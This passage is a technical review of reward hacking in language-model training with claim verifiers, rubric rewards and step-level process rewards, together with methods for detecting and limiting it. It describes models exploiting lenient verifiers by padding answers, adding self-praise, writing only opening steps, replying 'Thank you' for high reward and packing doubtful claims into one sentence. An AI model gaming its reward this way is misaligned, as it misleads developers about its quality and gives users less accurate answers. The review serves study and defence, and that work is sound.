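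A verifier that only checks whether a passage supports one sentence is less likely to favour length or tone than a judge that rates a whole answer. Random mistakes also tend to cancel over many verdicts. If a verifier gets 10% of its verdicts wrong at random, these mistakes alone give the score of a one-claim answer a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, compared with about 7 points for the average over 20 claims.

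A verifier's systematic errors don't average out across claims. If it tends to accept false claims that contain an exact date, for example, the model can put a date in every claim of a 20-claim answer and benefit from the same weakness 20 times. Separate scorers for relevance and completeness have their own weaknesses. Measuring something narrow doesn't by itself prevent exploitation. RadGraph F1 compares only clinical entities and relations, yet training on it halved the length of radiology reports.

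Using several scorers gives better protection when they all judge the same quality, because scorers for different qualities don't back each other up. Coste et al. (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, combined several reward models conservatively, and with PPO this always reduced over-optimisation. If three verifiers each miss a false claim 10% of the time, independently, and the reward requires all three to accept it, the claim passes only 0.1% of the time.

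In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on biographies of fixed length, ranking its answers either with FActScore, which checks every claim, or with ArmoRM, a general reward model that gives each answer a single score. In eight-sentence biographies, false claims fell from 12.0 to 3.8 with FActScore and to 8.9 with ArmoRM. In four-sentence biographies, they fell from 5.5 to 3.6 with FActScore but rose to 6.9 with ArmoRM. Training with FActScore did much better, but FActScore also measured the results, and ArmoRM was not designed to score factuality alone.

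### Rubrics with weak and strong verifiers

The most detailed evidence on how training exploits separate verdicts comes from rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used them to train models on medical and scientific questions. A verifier decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

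$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO using two verifiers, a weak one (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of the training verifier's newly accepted criteria that all three panel members rejected.

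| | Medicine, weak | Medicine, strong | Science, weak | Science, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Verdicts that wrongly accepted a criterion | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| New acceptances that the panel rejected | 39% → 65% | 15–21% | 63% → 75% | 19–28% |

With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. With the strong verifier, the two scores rose together, and the share of accepted answers that the panel rejected showed no upward trend. In medicine, that share also rose by about 25 percentage points when the researchers used the weak verifier to train models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem wasn't limited to the small model.

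Chance, rather than hacking, may explain part of that rise. The model writes new answers at each check, so some criteria that failed at the previous check pass by chance. Once real improvement slows, these make up a larger share of the newly passed criteria. But scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, also fell late in training. The weak verifier's model rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then dropped to 0.277. The strong verifier's model reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. The weak verifier still produced a real gain, which by the end of training was about 60% as large as the strong one's.

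The panel can also be wrong. When medical and science experts graded about 6,400 verdicts on answers by older GPT-4 models, the strong verifier agreed with them about as well as the panel members did. Its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met") was 80, compared with 79 to 81 for the panel members. Some of the strong verifier's apparent mistakes may therefore be the panel's. The weak verifier scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, so its extra errors are probably real.

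### Three recurring exploits

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly accepted criteria by the kind of mistake. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to state that Jensen Huang co-founded NVIDIA in California in 1993. A verifier could wrongly accept it in three ways:

| Mistake | Share of cases | Example of an accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Huang co-founded NVIDIA in 1993. |
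| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Huang has run NVIDIA since it began. |
| Matching the topic or a related idea | 29.4% | NVIDIA has its headquarters in California. |

The first mistake was common even though the verifier was instructed to reject a criterion if any part was missing. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same and barely changed during training. A better verifier reduced the number of exploits but did not eliminate any kind.

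Splitting text into atomic claims should prevent most mistakes that come from judging a partly true sentence as a whole, because each part gets its own verdict. The verifier can still misjudge a single claim. It might accept "founded in California" because a search result places the headquarters there, or treat a source as supporting a claim when the source only makes it plausible. Checklists of facts that an answer should contain, as in KLCF, are more prone to error because the verifier must also decide whether the answer stated each fact at all.

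### Higher rubric scores and more false claims

The strong verifier's medical model got worse by other standards even as its rubric score rose. Judges with the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. They also rated both models from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
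|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. They contained more claims and more false claims, but each claim may have been about as reliable as before. For a given prompt, answers that met more of the criteria asking for content tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). The rating scale was based on the number of errors, from 7 for none to 1 for five or more, so an answer could lose points just by being longer. The judges' instructions also included a warning against long lists with several mistakes. No human raters compared the answers.

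How far this applies to factuality rewards depends on what the criteria check. Many resemble factual claims, and 49.4% of the rubric weight was for including a specific statement, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. But 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, including topics, lists, disclaimers and style. Only 3.6% was for criteria that required the verifier to check whether what the answer said was true. These rubrics therefore mostly measured factual recall, and adding a false statement usually didn't lower the score.

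A reward for factual precision has the opposite weakness, because it penalises false additions but not omissions. The increase in false claims therefore points to a risk in checklists without a truthfulness term, but doesn't show that a claim verifier would have the same effect. The evidence on verifier mistakes is more applicable to claim verifiers, because both methods use a language model to make many narrow judgements.

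### A deliberately faulty component

In ordinary training, it is hard to identify which fault a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built a known fault into the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on an ordinary rubric score and added 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as certain words or praise for the answer itself. They tested four features on two sets of tasks.

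The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. Within each set of tasks, hacking began earlier when the feature appeared more often in good answers early in training. By the same reasoning, a factual verifier that is too lenient towards exact dates could be exploited early if answers with dates tend to be more accurate.

One faulty component of a reward can outweigh the benefit of the others. On HealthBench, ordinary rubric training raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4. When the reward also included a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1, below the starting level. With a bonus for particular words or for a blessing, the model still improved, but only to 44.4 and 43.2 respectively.

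### Setting a level for each reward term

Developers usually add reward terms with fixed weights, so a model is still rewarded for increasing a term after further increases have stopped helping. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) call the level at which a reward stops being useful its proxy point. They trained GPT-2 to continue conversations using two rewards. One compared its wording with a reference reply, and the other compared the intent, such as asking a question or giving information. They used the average of several other text measures as a stand-in for true quality.

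When they trained on either reward alone without a KL penalty, this quality score first rose and then fell, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. When they fitted a surface to both rewards together, the best levels differed from those for each reward alone. A made-up formula shows why. Let $a$ and $b$ be the levels of two rewards, and suppose true quality is

$$Q=2a+2b-a^2-b^2-ab$$

If $b=0$, quality peaks at $a=1$. In general, the best $a$ is $1-b/2$, so raising one reward lowers the best level of the other. Quality is highest at $a=b=2/3$, where $Q=1.33$. Setting both to 1, the best level for each on its own, gives $Q=1$, the same as using only one.

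Moskovitz and colleagues used these levels as constraints. Their most successful method keeps the model as close as possible to its starting point while bringing each reward to its target. If $v_i$ is the average reward for term $i$, $\theta_i$ its target and $v_{\mathrm{KL}}$ the negative of the KL divergence, the method optimises

$$v_{\mathrm{KL}}+\sum_i\lambda_i(v_i-\theta_i)$$

During training, each weight $\lambda_i$ rises while its reward is below the target and falls while the reward is above it. If the weight becomes negative, training pushes the reward back down. If the target were 12 correct claims per answer, for example, the weight on detail would rise while answers averaged 9 and fall once they averaged 15.

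This method and a variant that required each reward only to reach its target both beat ordinary PPO on the quality score. Raising or lowering the targets by 10% made the results worse, and targets taken from the joint surface worked better than targets set for each reward separately. The constrained method was also more stable when training ran three times as long.

Finding the targets took ten training runs, so the researchers also tested a search that adjusted the targets within one longer run. Both approaches need some measure of true quality. The evidence comes from a small 2019 model with no human ratings and two rewards, neither of which checked facts.

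Later work has used similar constraints in other settings. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) includes a version with one learned reward model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets minimum levels for several objectives. For factual answers, a minimum for relevance or detail could prevent blandness, but stopping a model from adding more facts than the reader needs would require an upper limit or an exact target.

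### Summed steps and the worst step

Adding up verdicts causes a further problem, which researchers have studied mainly in mathematics. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and PPO-style training credits a step with its own score plus those of later steps. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) found that adding up the scores this way taught a model to think about problems without solving them. In one wrong solution, the three opening steps of general thinking received returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. All six steps of the actual solution received negative returns, so the model could score higher by writing only the opening.

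One method replaces the sum of the step scores with the lowest score. The worst step and every step before it receive that score, and later steps receive zero. In practice, a formula that gives low scores most of the weight approximates this rule. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on sums collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. The worst-step rule raised the average to 49.3%, although the model began to exploit the scorer at step 270. Giving the training program the correct answers to a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the best average to 53.3%.

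Suppose a factual verifier gives each sentence in an answer a score from −1 to 1. Without a baseline or discounting, the two rules give these returns:

| Sentence | Score | Return from the sum | Return from the worst sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang is the chief executive of NVIDIA. | 0.9 | 1.9 | −0.8 |
| He co-founded the company in 1993 in Texas. | −0.8 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| It designs graphics processors. | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
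| Its headquarters are in Santa Clara. | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Under the sum, the false sentence has a positive return because two true ones follow it. The worst-sentence rule prevents this, because true sentences can't offset the error, but it also penalises the true opening sentence. That penalty makes more sense in a proof, where an early step often leads to a later mistake, than in a list of facts. A second, smaller error adds no penalty. Adding a sentence can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, so the rule favours short answers. If the verdicts are 0 or 1, the minimum is an all-or-nothing reward.

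Wu, Zhang and colleagues applied a worst-claim reward to facts. A second model, the critic, picks one claim that it expects to be false, and FActScore checks only that claim. The answer earns 1 if the claim passes and 0 if it fails, and the critic trains on the opposite reward. Qwen3-8B trained this way wrote eight-sentence biographies with an average of 3.0 false claims and 24.3 correct ones, compared with 3.8 and 25.1 when FActScore checked every claim. The method used less than a fifth as many checks. The rule's main weakness is that a model can avoid errors by writing less, which the experiment doesn't test because it fixed the number of sentences.

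Cheng and colleagues also describe hacks that depend on how the scorer divides the text. With one choice of baseline, the model put its whole solution into a single long step. A model trained on sentence-level verdicts could likewise pack several doubtful claims into one sentence and receive only one penalty. In another hack, the model replied "Thank you" or wrote nothing, and the scorer still gave it a high reward. The scorer evaluates each step without access to later ones, so it couldn't detect that no solution would follow. A factual verifier could also reward an answer that makes no claims, because such an answer contains no false ones.

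### Does a more accurate scorer train a better model?

The results with weak and strong rubric verifiers suggest that accuracy helps, but Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*. They trained reward models for relevance, factual consistency and completeness on the question-answering data from Fine-Grained RLHF, stopping at different points to obtain a range of accuracies. They then used these reward models to train three T5 models with PPO. For all three qualities, a reward model of moderate accuracy produced the best language model. The researchers suggest that the most accurate reward models led to overfitting.

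The evidence for this explanation is weak. The reward models for factual consistency were between 64% and 77% accurate, and the separate model that graded the results was 77.8% accurate. If the grader shared mistakes with some of the reward models, it could have scored their results too highly. Selection could also explain part of the pattern. Only one reward model can be the most accurate, so if all of them were equally useful for training, the best result would probably come from one of the others. The study used no human ratings, and its T5 models are small and old.

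Accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't measure everything that matters in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that other researchers have also found that more accurate reward models don't always produce better language models. Accuracy measures whether a scorer ranks pairs correctly, but not how far apart its scores are, which also affects the model's updates. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces over-optimisation to mistakes among the highest-scoring answers, where a scorer can't reliably tell excellent answers from very good ones. Average accuracy can hide such mistakes, so a developer should test a verifier on the trained model's best-scoring answers as well as on typical ones.

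### Tests for over-optimisation

Some tests can reveal a poor reward before training. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) compares the training reward with expert scores for several answers to the same prompt. The researchers subtract each scorer's average for that prompt, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. Suppose a verifier scores four answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, and an expert scores them 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4. The correlation is 0.89, so early training should also raise the expert's score. Subtracting the averages prevents differences between easy and hard prompts from inflating the result. But the test only covers answers the model already writes, so developers have to repeat it as training changes those answers. In the same study, a reward model that produced only a score led to over-optimisation within 200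 steps, even after each update with new feedback.

The simplest check during training is a second verifier that is not used in the reward. If the training score rises while the second verifier's score stalls or falls, the model is probably exploiting the first. Researchers have run this test for both sentence and entity rewards, but mostly on finished models. The gain from masking in Mask-DPO, for example, was much smaller on FActScore than on the verifier that had labelled the training data. In Gundersen and colleagues' RadGraph experiment, outside measures fell sharply. The second verifier should follow a different procedure, because if both use VeriScore, as in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' study, a fault in how it extracts claims could affect both scores.

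Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no second verifier. They show the model the rubric, have it write ten answers, and measure how much less likely those answers would be without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to meet the criteria unaided. With the weak verifiers, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward kept rising. The method needs a list of criteria, so it could work with a checklist of facts but not directly with a reward that only checks the claims in an answer.

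Human ratings are the most direct check on mistakes that language models share. Wu, Hu and colleagues collected them for sentence rewards and Delbrouck and colleagues for entity rewards, but both groups tested small models from before 2025. The samples were also small. With 200 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 7 percentage points, so a modest loss of usefulness could go unnoticed. The main evaluations of RadVLM, KERM, ESC-RL and HERO were automatic.

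Detecting blandness also requires separate measures of detail and relevance at several points in training. Plotting them against KL divergence instead of training steps makes rewards easier to compare, because one reward may change the model much faster than another. A fall in either measure while factual precision keeps rising would show roughly where to stop. Moskovitz and colleagues plotted their quality score against KL divergence, but for rewards based on wording and intent. Wu, Hu and colleagues tracked relevance, factual consistency and completeness for sentence rewards, but they plotted them against training steps and used the same reward models they had trained on. Chen, Zhu and colleagues recorded KL divergence for similar rewards but did not plot independently judged detail and relevance against it. Published comparisons of entity rewards mostly cover finished models, so they can't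 show when the reports started to lose useful findings.
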